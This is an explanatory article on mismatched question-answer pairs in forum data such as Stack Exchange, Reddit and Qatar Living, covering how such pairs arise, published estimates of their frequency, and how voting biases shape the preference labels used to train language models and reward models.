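# Mismatched question-answer pairs in forum data and what language models learn from them

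## How forum questions and answers become training data

On question-and-answer forums, people post questions, other people answer them, and readers vote the answers up or down. Stack Exchange is a network of such sites, each on its own subject, and includes the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Quora and large parts of Reddit work in a similar way. Together these sites hold tens of millions of human answers, most with votes that roughly show what readers thought of them. Researchers have used this material to train language models (the programs behind chatbots) both to answer questions and to judge answers. This use assumes that the text posted under a question answers it, but sometimes it does not. A *mismatched pair* is a question stored with an answer that does not address it, and its effect on a model depends on how the forum data is collected and processed before training.

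### The thread and the data dump

A Stack Exchange thread starts with a question, which has a short title and a longer body where the asker explains the problem, often with code or a picture. The answers appear below it. Readers vote on the question and on each answer, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. People can also leave comments, which are short notes under the question or an answer, to ask for details, object, or point to another page. Reddit has no acceptance mark, and every reply there is a comment. The comments that reply directly to the post serve as answers.

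Researchers mostly work from bulk copies of the sites, called data dumps. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) describes a quarterly release of posts, votes, comments, edit histories and links between posts, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the material with attribution. Questions and answers share one table. Each row has a number, a type, a text and a score. A question's row also has the title and the number of the accepted answer, if there is one, while an answer's row has the number of its "parent" question. For example, one row in the dataset *stackoverflow posts* is a short answer about converting a number in a program. It has the parent number 4, an empty title field and a score of 522.

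Comments, individual votes and earlier versions of posts are in other large tables. The copy of the Stack Overflow dump distributed by the database company ClickHouse runs to April 2024 and has about 60 million posts, 90 million comments and 239 million votes. Pipelines build question-answer pairs by joining answers to questions by the parent number, and most then drop the comments. The parent number shows which question someone posted the answer under, but not whether the text answers that question.

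The dump has become harder to get. In July 2024 the company moved downloads to users' profile pages, one site at a time. Users and moderators argued over the change in Meta Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*. Volunteers now gather the pieces and re-upload them, most recently in a *Stack Exchange data dump* that runs to 31 March 2026. According to the notes to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), the company began adding watermarks, meaning junk data, to the dumps in June 2025, though the volunteers had found none in the December release.

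### Two kinds of training example

The simpler use is *supervised fine-tuning*. A developer takes a language model that has already learned from a great mass of general text and trains it further to reproduce given answers to given questions. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training loss adds up how improbable it found each token of the stored answer:

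loss = −[log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …]

Training lowers this number, which makes the stored answer more probable after that question and, to some extent, after similar ones. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call this method imitation learning. They found that it worked much better when the loss counted only the answer's tokens. The loss includes no signal that an answer is a bad example, so, as they point out, a developer must either keep only the very best answers, which shrinks the dataset, or train the model to imitate many mediocre ones.

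A *preference pair* consists of two answers to one question, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Developers use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, which Askell and colleagues call a preference model. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. Developers can use this score to pick the best of several candidate answers, or as the reward when a language model learns by trial and error.

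The usual way to train a reward model goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of two answers to the same question. In the form that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, give it,

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The *Bradley-Terry loss* for a preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcome:

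loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises its score and lowers the other. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the answering model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both scores leaves it unchanged, so a pair can't teach the model whether either answer was good enough. If one answer is off-topic, the pair teaches the model to prefer relevant answers when the off-topic one is rejected, and the reverse when it is chosen. If both answers miss the question, one is still labeled as better, and training still separates their scores based on whatever other differences the answers have.

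### From votes to pairs

No forum labels its answers "chosen" and "rejected", so researchers derive the labels from votes. Askell and colleagues gave each Stack Exchange answer a score by this rule:

- take log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number;
- add 1 if the asker accepted the answer;
- if the vote count is negative, give the answer −1 instead.

For example, a question might have two answers. The asker accepted the first, which has 14 upvotes. It gets 4 points for its votes, since log₂(15) is about 3.9 and rounds up, and 1 for acceptance, for a total of 5. The second has 3 upvotes and was not accepted, so its score is log₂(4), or 2. The first answer becomes "chosen" and the second "rejected".

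Because of the logarithm, going from 3 upvotes to 7 adds as much to the score as going from 7 to 15, so a very popular answer does not score hundreds of times higher than a decent one. Acceptance adds the same amount as one of these steps. Rounding also creates ties. Any two unaccepted answers with between 11 and 21 upvotes score 4, and an accepted answer with 3 upvotes ties with an unaccepted one that has 8. Askell and colleagues sampled two answers with different scores for each question, skipping questions where they could not, and got 5.8 million training pairs. The rule uses only the vote count and the acceptance mark, and no person or program compares the answer with the question at any point.

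For Reddit, they labelled the comment with more upvotes as the better one, which gave another 1.1 million pairs. They did try to keep "poor or irrelevant data" out of the Reddit set, but they filtered by where a comment came from, using only a list of communities they thought good and removing deleted comments and comments by bots.

Other teams used different cutoffs. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) started from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts with about 3.4 answers each, and kept a question only if at least one pair of its answers differed by 30% or more in upvotes. A wider gap presumably makes the label more stable, but the label still comes from votes, which are an unreliable guide to whether an answer fits its question.

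### The main datasets and their use today

Three public collections come up often. The first is Stack Exchange preferences, from a team at the AI company Hugging Face, which groups the answers to each question together with their scores. The second, StackExchange Paired, is a ready-made version of the first, with more than ten million rows and at most ten pairs per question. The third, ELI5, is named after the Reddit community "Explain Like I'm Five". Facebook's AI researchers made it in 2019. It has about 270,000 entries from three communities, with comments and their scores but no preference labels.

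Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built the third, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, from 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. They argue that raw scores are not enough to infer a preference, because earlier comments are visible for longer and so collect more votes. They therefore chose pairs in which the *later* comment had the higher score, and treated that comment as preferred. Both comments also needed a score of at least 2, which on Reddit means at least one more upvote than downvotes. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes the differences in quality between the paired comments as "often subtle".

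Academic researchers still use these collections. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes preference pairs from four subject areas of the Stanford dataset. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses both the Stanford pairs and the Stack Exchange preferences for fine-tuning and preference training. *LLUMI* (2026) also uses Reddit votes for both fine-tuning and preference training, to build a model that writes supportive replies to posts about mental health. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used far more data, about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, and wrote that AI developers had rarely used forum votes on a large scale before.

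Other recent projects keep the forum's questions but not its answers. *Nemotron-Math* (2025) took 262,000 mathematics questions from Stack Exchange and had a model write the solutions. *FlexOlmo* (2025) filtered pairs of Reddit posts and comments, then had a model turn the text into academic-style multiple-choice questions. A muddled question can still cause problems in such data, but an off-topic reply is no longer the answer a model learns to copy.

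Reward models have moved away from forums as well. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train reward models on about 155,000 votes from users of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. *RightDiff* (2026) uses datasets such as HelpSteer3, for which professional annotators judged answers and explained their reasons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one reason for the shift: comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, since each model has its own writing habits. Human forum posts differ greatly from such answers.

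It is unclear how much forum data goes into the leading commercial models, because the companies do not publish their training recipes. According to the textbook, even the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Stack Overflow sells access to more than 58 million questions and answers for training, and presumably has buyers. It reports on its sales page that fine-tuning MPT 30B, a model now several generations old, on this data raised the share of "perfect" answers from about 14% to 32% on the company's own test set. Findings about mismatched forum pairs therefore apply most directly to published models with known training data, and only by inference to the rest.

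### What counts as a mismatch

The sample record on the Stanford dataset's page includes an answer that doesn't match its question. Someone on a cooking forum asks, "What's the best way to disassemble raspberries?" The asker wants to separate them down to single seeds, has been using tweezers, and has about ten pounds to finish by the weekend. One commenter suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that cooks use to free citrus segments from their membranes. The other says that raspberry juice leaves a bright stain that fades within weeks, and hopes that "she" gets nice photos of the stains on her dress.

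The question doesn't mention a dress. The picture that the asker linked to might explain it, but a model in training gets only the text. The stain comment is a *tangential answer*, a mismatched answer that shares the question's subject (raspberries) but answers something else. It may be entirely true, and it is pleasantly written. It also had more upvotes than downvotes, which the dataset requires.

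A mismatched answer may not even be tangential to the question. Someone might post instructions for resetting a router under the raspberry question by mistake. A wrong answer can still match its question. If someone claimed that boiling the raspberries for an hour would remove the seeds cleanly and leave the fruit whole, they would be wrong, because the fruit would break down, but the answer would still propose a way to do what the asker wants. A reply such as "pectinex weak soln few hrs keep checkin" is poorly written, but it also addresses the question.

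These faults need different tests. Fact-checking would catch the boiling advice but accept the stain comment, and a grammar check would remove the only usable reply. Rosset and colleagues similarly treat usefulness, relevance and truthfulness as separate principles and construct separate training pairs for each.

A *premise-rejecting answer*, which says that the question rests on a false or unwise assumption, also looks like a mismatch but is none of these. Somebody might tell the asker not to bother separating raspberry seeds, because no guest will notice and ten pounds of fruit will spoil before anyone can finish the job with tweezers. The reply gives no method for taking raspberries apart, but it addresses the request by giving a reason against it, which may be the most useful response the asker gets. Askell and colleagues count such behaviour as part of helpfulness. In their example,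 a person asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level programming language, and a good assistant might suggest another approach.

Imagining a reply under a different question helps show whether it is mismatched. The stain comment would fit better under a question about laundry, but the advice to put down the tweezers makes sense only under the question that prompted it. A premise-rejecting answer can still be mistaken or badly put. Cases are harder to classify when the answerer thinks the question is unwise, doesn't say so, and answers a better question instead. Without the stated objection, that reply is tangential, even if the advice is sound.

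## How mismatched pairs arise and how common they are

Some question-answer pairs are mismatched from the start because the reply doesn't answer the question. Others match at first and become mismatched later, when people change the thread or a script splits it into training examples. A better script can recover an answer that a careless one split up, but it can't fix a pair whose reply never contained an answer. So it helps to know where the mismatches in a dataset came from, as well as how many there are.

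### Replies that never answered the question

Stack Exchange lets almost anyone post an answer, but new users must earn reputation points before they can comment on other people's posts. A newcomer who wants to comment therefore has a reason to post the comment as an answer. Readers can flag such a post as "not an answer". One long-standing user of Server Fault, the Stack Exchange site for system administrators, says the flag is for commentary on the question or on another answer, reports of having the same problem, unrelated new questions, "random waffle" and gibberish.

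Qatar Living, a forum for residents of Qatar, has no separate place for comments, so answers and comments appear in one list under each question. Researchers have annotated thousands of its threads for SemEval, a series of competitions that test language-processing systems on shared data. *SemEval-2015 Task 3* (Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2015) prints one of these threads. Someone asks whether the fast-food chain MarryBrown has a branch other than the one in Freej Nasser, where parking is difficult. Two people mention a branch in Najma, and both add that the gravy runs out. One person only complains about the gravy. Another says that the chicken tastes like paper, and plans to buy gravy at MarryBrown and chicken at KFC. Someone who had already given a useful answer returns to ask which company holds the franchise.

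Annotators marked four of the eight comments as good and four as bad, but the difference between good and bad was sometimes small. They accepted a comment from someone who had been to the Najma branch and found no gravy, but rejected one from someone who had been there the night before and found it awful. The asker could learn from either comment that the branch exists.

Replies to another answer are harder to spot, because they often use the question's words. In *Global Thread-Level Inference for Comment Classification in Community Question Answering*, Joty, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2015) describe someone who wants a driving licence but whose Qatari identity card lists the occupation only as "Employee". One person explains that the word covers everybody in a company, and another thinks the chances are low because the card should name an actual profession. A third, addressing "dear richard",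 corrects his reading of the question. That reply mentions the driving licence and discusses what the asker meant, but it doesn't tell the asker anything, and the annotators judged it bad. A training pair made from the question and this reply would leave out Richard's comment.

Another of their threads is about what to give a friend who is moving to Qatar to teach. One reply thanks everyone and asks for more suggestions, which makes it useless as a training answer. A reply can also depend on other replies and still answer the question. In the same thread, "Ditto on the books and dvd's" was labelled good, since it names two possible gifts.

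### Threads that change after the answer

Jin and Servant note in *What Edits Are Done on The Highly Answered Questions in Stack Overflow* that the site allows people to edit questions without peer review. An edit that improves a question can make its existing answers wrong. Suppose someone asks how to sort a list of names in Python and is told to call `sort()`. The asker then adds that the names are Hungarian and that `sort()` puts every name beginning with Á after Z. The old answer keeps its votes and its link to the question, but it now recommends something the question says doesn't work.

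The dump includes earlier versions of posts, so a developer could restore the question as it stood when the answer appeared. A pipeline that joins answers to questions by parent number uses the latest version of the question instead. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often this produces a mismatched pair.

Moderators sometimes merge two questions that look like duplicates, which moves the answers to one question under the other. For example, one person might ask how to delete a folder from the Windows command prompt, and another might ask how to do it in PowerShell, a different command program. If a moderator merges the two questions, some of the answers will give commands for the wrong program.

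Nobody appears to have counted how many answers merges have misplaced, but annotators have tested how often answers to one question also answer a similar one. In *SemEval-2016 Task 3*, Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues (2016) took 387 Qatar Living questions and used Google to find ten similar threads for each. Annotators then judged the first ten comments of each thread against the original question. Only 3,836 of 38,690 comments, or 10%, were good answers to it. In the new test set for the 2017 competition, *SemEval-2017 Task 3*, the figure was 246 of 8,800, or 3%.

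Moderators choose more carefully than a search engine does. Annotators judged about 60% of the similar threads in the 2016 data irrelevant to the original question, and moderators would not merge those. The results are therefore more of a warning about pipelines that attach answers to new questions based on similar wording than about merged threads.

### Pairs that extraction spoils

Many datasets keep only the title of a question. *StaQC* (Yao, Weld and colleagues, 2018), for example, contains question-code pairs from Stack Overflow, about 148,000 for Python and 120,000 for SQL, a database query language. Its titles average nine words. One reads "Dictionary in python problem", and the code stored with it is a single line that gets the successors of a start state. The body of the post presumably explained the problem. Without it, nobody can tell what a good answer would be, and a model can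 learn very little from the pair. Yao and colleagues attribute some of their own selection model's mistakes to not seeing the body.

Flattening a conversation also creates mismatched pairs. In an example from the 2016 competition, someone asks whether any place in Qatar sells scented massage oils. The first reply says yes and describes where the place is. The asker responds, "whats the name of the shop?" This is a reply to the first comment, but in a flat list it becomes an answer to the original question. Reddit nests its replies, so a script can avoid this problem by keeping only those made directly to the post. A script that collects every comment on the page produces many such pairs, because most comments in a long discussion reply to other comments.

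For code datasets, the script must also extract the code from answers that mix code and prose. *Noisy Pair Corrector for Dense Retrieval* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training search models with faulty pairs, gives an example from StaQC. The question, "Sending a Dictionary using Sockets in Python", is about sending a set of labelled values (a dictionary) over a connection that programs use to exchange data (a socket). The stored code imports Python's library for JSON, a text format for data, and converts data to JSON text and back, but it never opens a socket or sends anything.

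A socket carries bytes, so a program has to convert a dictionary before sending it, and the snippet may have been one part of a complete answer. On its own it is a tangential answer, because it addresses how to turn a dictionary into text. That topic is close enough to the stored question that the pair might pass a quick check for shared vocabulary.

Yao and colleagues show how one good answer can yield both kinds of pair. Someone asked for an elegant Python function to convert names like "CamelCase" to "camel_case". The accepted answer has four blocks of code:

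- a function that does the conversion;
- a demonstration of its output;
- a version that runs faster when a program calls it many times;
- the single line `import re`, a reminder to load a library.

The asker accepted the post as a whole. A script that pairs each block with the question creates two sound pairs and two mismatched ones. Running the code wouldn't identify the mismatched pairs, because `import re` runs without error but does nothing the asker wanted. Earlier studies cited by Yao and colleagues also found that about 74% of Python and 88% of SQL snippets on Stack Overflow don't parse or run as posted, though many still contain the important part of an answer.

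### About half of the comments on Qatar Living

The 2015 SemEval competition has the most detailed count of what people write under forum questions. Nakov and colleagues first had several people label a small trial set, used that experience to write guidelines, and then hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Three to five workers judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. If the workers tied, the organisers dropped the comment, and sometimes the whole question.

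The Qatar Living training set has 16,541 comments on 2,600 questions. The workers labelled 8,069 of them Good (49%), 1,659 Potential (10%) and 6,813 Bad (41%). A Potential comment may help the asker but doesn't answer the question, so the mismatched pairs include both Potential and Bad comments, about 51% of the total. Of the Bad comments, 3,755 were dialogue between users. Stack Exchange has a separate place for dialogue, and most pipelines discard it. Without the dialogue, 63% of the remaining Qatar Living comments are Good, and 37% still don't answer the question, on a forum where moderators seldom step in.

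Later rounds used the same forum and got different results. The middle row below leaves out comments that the organisers carried over from 2015.

| Comments judged against their own question | How the organisers chose them | Good | Potentially useful | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 training set, 16,541 (Nakov and colleagues) | Dropped comments on which workers tied | 49% | 10% | 41% |
| New in 2016, 23,610 (Nakov and colleagues) | First ten comments of threads with at least ten; dropped none | 37% | 17% | 46% |
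| 2017 test set, 2,930 (*SemEval-2017 Task 3*) | First ten comments; no middle category | 52% | – | 48% |

Within the same forum, the share of good comments ranges from 37% to 52%. Part of the gap between 2015 and 2016 probably comes from the choice of threads, since a thread with ten or more comments has more room for chat. Dropping disputed comments may also have raised the 2015 figure, if the comments the workers disagreed on were mostly weak. Some of the 2016 labels are also worse, because the instructions for part of the training data confused workers, who often judged comments against the wrong question.

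The categories don't correspond exactly to mismatch either. Under the 2016 guidelines, a comment is Good if part of it directly answers at least one part of the question, so a long comment that is mostly off-topic can qualify. Bad comments answer no part and offer nothing useful, such as thanks, jokes and attacks on other users. The guidelines don't cover answers that reject the question's premise. A comment telling the asker to give up on the driving licence and take taxis could fall into any of the three categories, depending on the annotator.

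The released comments also don't include votes, so the rate covers everything people posted, and we can't tell whether keeping only the popular comments would lower it.

### One ELI5 answer in ten

In *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, Xu, Li and Choi (2022) asked crowd workers whether each of 1,035 answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, formed a valid pair with its question. The question had to make sense and ask only one thing, and the answer had to address it properly without rejecting any of its assumptions. Three people judged each pair, and if exactly two accepted it, a fourth decided. Agreement between workers was moderate before the fourth votes, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.51, and rose to 0.70 after them, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

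The workers found no valid answer in 10% of the ELI5 pairs. This is the figure closest to a mismatch rate, and for a sample of this size it has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. They found 19% of the pairs invalid for any reason, which also includes nonsensical questions (1%), questions that ask several things at once (4%), and answers that reject a presupposition of the question (10%). Answers of this last kind don't count as mismatched. Some pairs were invalid for more than one reason, so these three percentages and the 10% with no valid answer add up to more than 19%.

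They applied the same test to 100 question-answer pairs from WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project in which trained workers searched the web to answer questions from ELI5. Of these pairs, 1% had no valid answer and 2% were invalid for any reason. The first figure rests on one answer, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Even so, it is well below the rate for volunteers on Reddit. In a third set, which matches Wikipedia paragraphs to questions that people had typed into Google, 15% had no valid answer. Wikipedia's editors never saw the questions, and their paragraphs often covered only part of what someone had asked.

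The 10% figure covers only answers of three to fifteen sentences. Xu and colleagues removed the rest, which made up 42% of the ELI5 sample. Most thank-you notes, jokes and one-line replies would fall in that group, so the rate among all Reddit replies is probably higher, but no one in the study judged the removed answers.

Valid answers contain stray material as well. Linguistics students labelled the role of each sentence in the pairs judged valid. In ELI5, 18% of the sentences gave related information that nobody had asked for, and another 10% served other purposes, such as pointing to another community or reacting to other replies. One answer to a question about celibacy in the Catholic and Protestant churches begins by complaining about "the amount of misinformation upvoted", and a model that learns to reproduce the answer also learns to reproduce the complaint.

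### Code that doesn't solve the problem on its own

For StaQC, Yao and colleagues hired four undergraduates to read accepted answers to how-to questions on Stack Overflow. Each answer had more than one block of code. For each block, two students decided whether they could solve the problem with that code alone, and the researchers kept the label only if both agreed. About 44% of the resulting 4,884 Python blocks and 57% of the 3,637 SQL blocks were complete solutions.

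By this standard, a script that pairs every block with the question would therefore be wrong more than half the time for Python. Taking only the first block works better, since it was a complete solution in 68% of the Python cases and 76% of the SQL cases in the test set. But the standard is strict. The first step of a three-step solution fails it, even though such a step addresses the question more than a printout of the results does. The failure rates are best read as an upper limit on mismatch for answers of this type.

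The students' labels cover only a small part of StaQC. A trained model chose another 60,083 Python pairs and 41,826 SQL pairs from answers with several blocks. It combined three classifiers and used a block only when all three gave it the same label. On test blocks where the three labels matched, the label was correct 91% of the time for Python and 93% for SQL.

Most of the dataset had no such check. When an accepted answer contained exactly one block of code, Yao and colleagues automatically paired that block with the question's title. These pairs make up 58% of StaQC's Python pairs and 63% of its SQL pairs. The questions were selected by a program meant to find "how to" questions, but about a third of those it selected were of some other type. Someone who asks *why* a program behaves oddly usually needs an explanation, and a block of code from the answer may only illustrate it.

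Yin, Deng and colleagues (2018) tested the same shortcut by hand in *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow*, which introduced CoNaLa, a dataset that links short descriptions of tasks to the code that performs them. They looked at 418 Python and 200 Java questions, most of them heavily viewed, and kept the 254 that asked how to do something. One researcher then marked the exact lines in each question's three top-scoring answers that carried out the task. Pairing a question's title with the only code block in its accepted answer gave a correct pair roughly 50% to 60% of the time.

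This doesn't mean that 40% to 50% of StaQC's unchecked pairs are mismatched. In close to 70% of the Python cases, Yin and colleagues marked only part of a code block. The rest might load a library, set up a sample list or print the result. Their test would presumably count a whole block with one right line and three lines of preparation as an error, though a programmer would find the answer at once. Yin and colleagues also warn that annotators have trouble telling wrong solutions from unusual ones that work.

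Zhang and colleagues write that StaQC has "numerous" mismatched pairs, but they don't give a count. Of the four pairs they list as flagged by their method, two are clearly mismatched. A question about the most common first name among a website's users has only `import operator` as its answer, and one about finding text files that lack a certain string comes with code that removes even numbers from a list. The third is the vague dictionary question. But the fourth looks fine. Its title is about splitting the words in a nested list into letters, and the code does that if each inner list holds one word, so the method's flags can't replace a hand count. The researchers created the paper's 20% and 50% noise levels by shuffling pairs in two trivia and search datasets, so those figures don't estimate how common mismatches are in forums either.

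### No count for a whole Stack Exchange dump

Nobody appears to have published a hand-checked mismatch rate for a full Stack Exchange dump or a random sample of one. Moderation records are the closest substitute, but a poor one. Stack Exchange (2024) reports that Server Fault recorded about 7,100 flags on answers over twelve months, about 6,000 of them from ordinary users, but its table doesn't separate "not an answer" from spam, rudeness and other reasons. Even a separate count would miss mismatched answers that nobody flagged and would include some flags that moderators rejected as mistaken.

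Many flagged posts also never reach a dump, because the site deletes them. According to Meta Stack Exchange's *What is the "not an answer" flag and what is its purpose?*, a flag normally sends the answer to a queue where experienced users review it. Reviewers can delete the answer through this queue with six votes (four on Stack Overflow), but only if its score is zero or negative. Moderators can still delete answers with positive scores. The mismatched answers that survive in a dump are therefore likely to be ones that somebody liked, so searching for low scores may miss them.

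Waiting for the site to delete bad answers doesn't seem to help much. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) compares two dumps, from September 2023 and April 2024. Of 3.55 million answers in the first, 4,663 (0.13%) were missing from the second. That count covers deletions for every reason, including suspected use of a language model, which was grounds for removal under the rules. The answers dated from January 2019 to August 2023, so most had already been through any early review by the time of the first dump.

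A proper measurement wouldn't be very expensive. If the true rate were near 10%, a random sample of 1,000 answers would estimate it to within about two percentage points. Deciding what to sample is harder, because a sample from all sites together would contain mostly programming answers and give little information about cooking or philosophy. Annotators would also need to see the question's body, pictures and earlier versions. Otherwise, they could mistake errors made by the extraction script for mismatches on the forum. All the hand counts above use posts from before ChatGPT. People have since posted answers written by language models, and no one has measured whether these match their questions more or less often.

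### Rates for answers and rates for pairs

The studies judged different kinds of text by different standards, so an average of their rates, something like 30%, wouldn't describe any real dataset. The SemEval annotators judged every sort of comment on Qatar Living, a chatty local forum, while Xu and colleagues judged explanations of three to fifteen sentences. The StaQC students judged fragments of answers that an asker had already accepted. They asked whether each fragment was enough by itself, a standard that most Qatar Living comments were never meant to meet.

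The rate of mismatched pairs is better estimated from the count that most resembles the data in question. For explanations from Reddit, after removal of very short and very long replies, 10% is a reasonable guess. For code that a script extracts from Stack Overflow answers, the rate depends mostly on the script. No good figure exists for whole answers on Stack Exchange, the kind of text in the large preference datasets. The rate there is probably well below Qatar Living's 51%, since dialogue is kept out of the answers and reviewers remove some of the worst posts, but that is a judgement based on how the sites work.

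Preference data needs one more step, because each example contains two answers. If a share *m* of answers is mismatched, and mismatches fall at random, then

P(at least one of two answers is mismatched) = 1 − (1 − *m*)²

With *m* at 10%, 19% of preference pairs contain a mismatched answer, and in 1% both answers are mismatched.

Mismatches probably cluster within threads. In the 2015 SemEval test set, about half the comments were labeled as answering the question, so two comments picked at random would have the same label about 50% of the time. Joty and colleagues' results imply that two comments from the same thread had the same label 69% of the time. Long threads weigh heavily in that figure, since a thread with 66 comments supplies 2,145 pairs, but it still suggests clustering. Clustering leaves fewer preference pairs with one relevant and one irrelevant answer, and more in which both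 answers miss the question and the votes have to reflect something other than relevance.

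## Why votes reward answers that miss the question

A mismatched answer that stays on the site can still collect votes, and those votes decide whether it becomes the chosen or the rejected answer in a preference pair. Some voters came to the page with a different problem, and many vote for whichever answer is at the top. Mismatched answers can therefore rank higher than they would if every voter read the whole question, compared all the answers with it and voted for the best fit.

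### What a vote records

Stack Exchange users vote an answer up if they find it helpful and down if they find it unhelpful or irrelevant, but they don't record what they needed help with. They need 15 reputation points to vote. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) call this requirement a barrier to entry, because people typically earn points when others vote for their posts. Most voters have therefore taken part in the site before, but they may never have had the asker's problem.

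Suppose someone titles a question "How do I remove the password from a PDF?" and explains in the body that they have forgotten the password. Someone replies that they should open the file with the password and save a copy without it, which is no use to the asker. Over the next few years, thousands of people who know their password and want to stop typing it find the page through a search engine. Those with accounts vote for the answer because it helped them. The answer still doesn't match the full question, but it does match the title, so the pair is mismatched unless a pipeline keeps only the title.

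Nobody seems to have measured how many votes come from visitors like these, or how many voters read the whole question. The closest evidence is about news links. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) cites a finding by Glenski and colleagues that most Reddit users don't read the article they vote on. A forum question is usually shorter than an article, so fewer people may skip it.

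People also reward answers for reasons other than usefulness. Burghardt and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Oh of the comments askers left on answers at Yahoo! Answers, another question-and-answer site. Askers' main reasons for picking a best answer included social and emotional ones, as well as content and utility. A reply can therefore win because it is funny or kind, even if it doesn't address the question.

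### Answers at the top of the page

Stack Exchange shows the highest-scoring answer first by default, and votes from readers who see it first help keep it there. But good answers also rise to the top, so counting votes by position can't show how many votes are due to the position itself.

In an experiment reported in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) hired workers on Mechanical Turk to choose the most correct answer to real questions from Stack Exchange's forum for English learners. Each question came with either two or eight answers. One group of 270 workers saw the answers in random order without scores. Another 228 saw them sorted by score, but the scores were random numbers, so this order was random too. In the second group, workers chose the upper of two answers 58% of the time, and one of the upper four of eight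 68% of the time. Chance would give 50% in both cases. Workers who saw no scores also favoured early answers in lists of eight, but with only two answers they tended to pick the second, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, then began shuffling them. On Stack Overflow, voters were up to 30% more likely to choose the older of two tied answers when it always came first than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, the probability was about 0.45 under the old rule and 0.35 under the new one. The tied answers showed the same score, so voters weren't simply following the higher score.

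The researchers then looked at ordinary votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. On pages with two answers, voters favoured the top one almost exactly as much as the workers had when invented scores set the order. Real scores presumably put better answers on top, so if voters were mainly judging quality, they should have favoured the top answer more than the workers did. On pages with eight answers, voters did favour it more, so quality may count for more there.

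Position bias helps any answer that gets ahead to stay ahead, whether or not it matches the question. A mismatched answer can get ahead because it contains a joke or because a few visitors with a different problem voted for it.

Burghardt and colleagues (2016) used 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities to estimate how twelve features of an answer relate to its chance of getting the next vote. The two strongest predictors were its position on the page and its share of all the words in the thread's answers. Both mattered more as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20. Word count by itself had a slightly negative effect, so voters seem drawn to an answer that takes up more of the page than the other answers. They warn that they can't fully separate voters' response to position and relative length from real differences in quality, and that people who vote late in a long thread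 may be less careful.

Long threads yield far more preference pairs than short ones. Unless a developer limits the number of pairs per question, much of the data will come from crowded threads, where votes depend most on layout.

Acceptance distorts votes as well. Voters were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker accepted it, although its text hadn't changed. The scoring rule that Askell and colleagues used then adds a point for acceptance, so the asker's opinion counts directly and again through the votes it attracted. Askers also relied more on page order than voters did, which makes their acceptance a doubtful check on whether an answer fits the question.

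### Early votes and well-known users

The best-known experiment on herding, the habit of following earlier voters, took place on a news site that MIT News compares to Reddit. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied 101,281 comments over five months and gave a random selection an artificial upvote or downvote. The upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The downvote had no such lasting effect because other users corrected it. An undeserved first upvote on an off-topic reply may therefore have a lasting effect on its score.

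Herding looks weaker on Stack Exchange. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the displayed scores had no clear effect of their own once Burghardt and colleagues accounted for position, though they did make workers favour the top answers more. Dev and colleagues reached a similar view from the sites' logs. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding something that changes an answer's position, for example, but affects its votes in no other way. Ordinary regression overstated the effect of initial votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, probably because good answers attract votes both early and late. It understated the effect of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9.

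Ordinary regression also underestimated the influence of the answerer's gold badges, which the site awards for past contributions, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. In the 2016 study, reputation seemed to matter little. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dev and colleagues found that badges influence votes more than the reputation score does. A user with gold badges may therefore get more votes for a passing remark than a newcomer gets for answering the question.

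More recently, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, tried to remove these distortions from the votes. They model the chance that a vote on an answer is positive as

P(positive vote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D))

Here *q* is the answer's quality, *R* is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, *L* is its relative length, and *D* is its position, with 1 at the top. The other three letters are the strengths of these influences, which Liu and colleagues estimate from the order in which votes arrived. They can then work out how people would vote if every answer had the same position and voting history, and rank the answers by the result.

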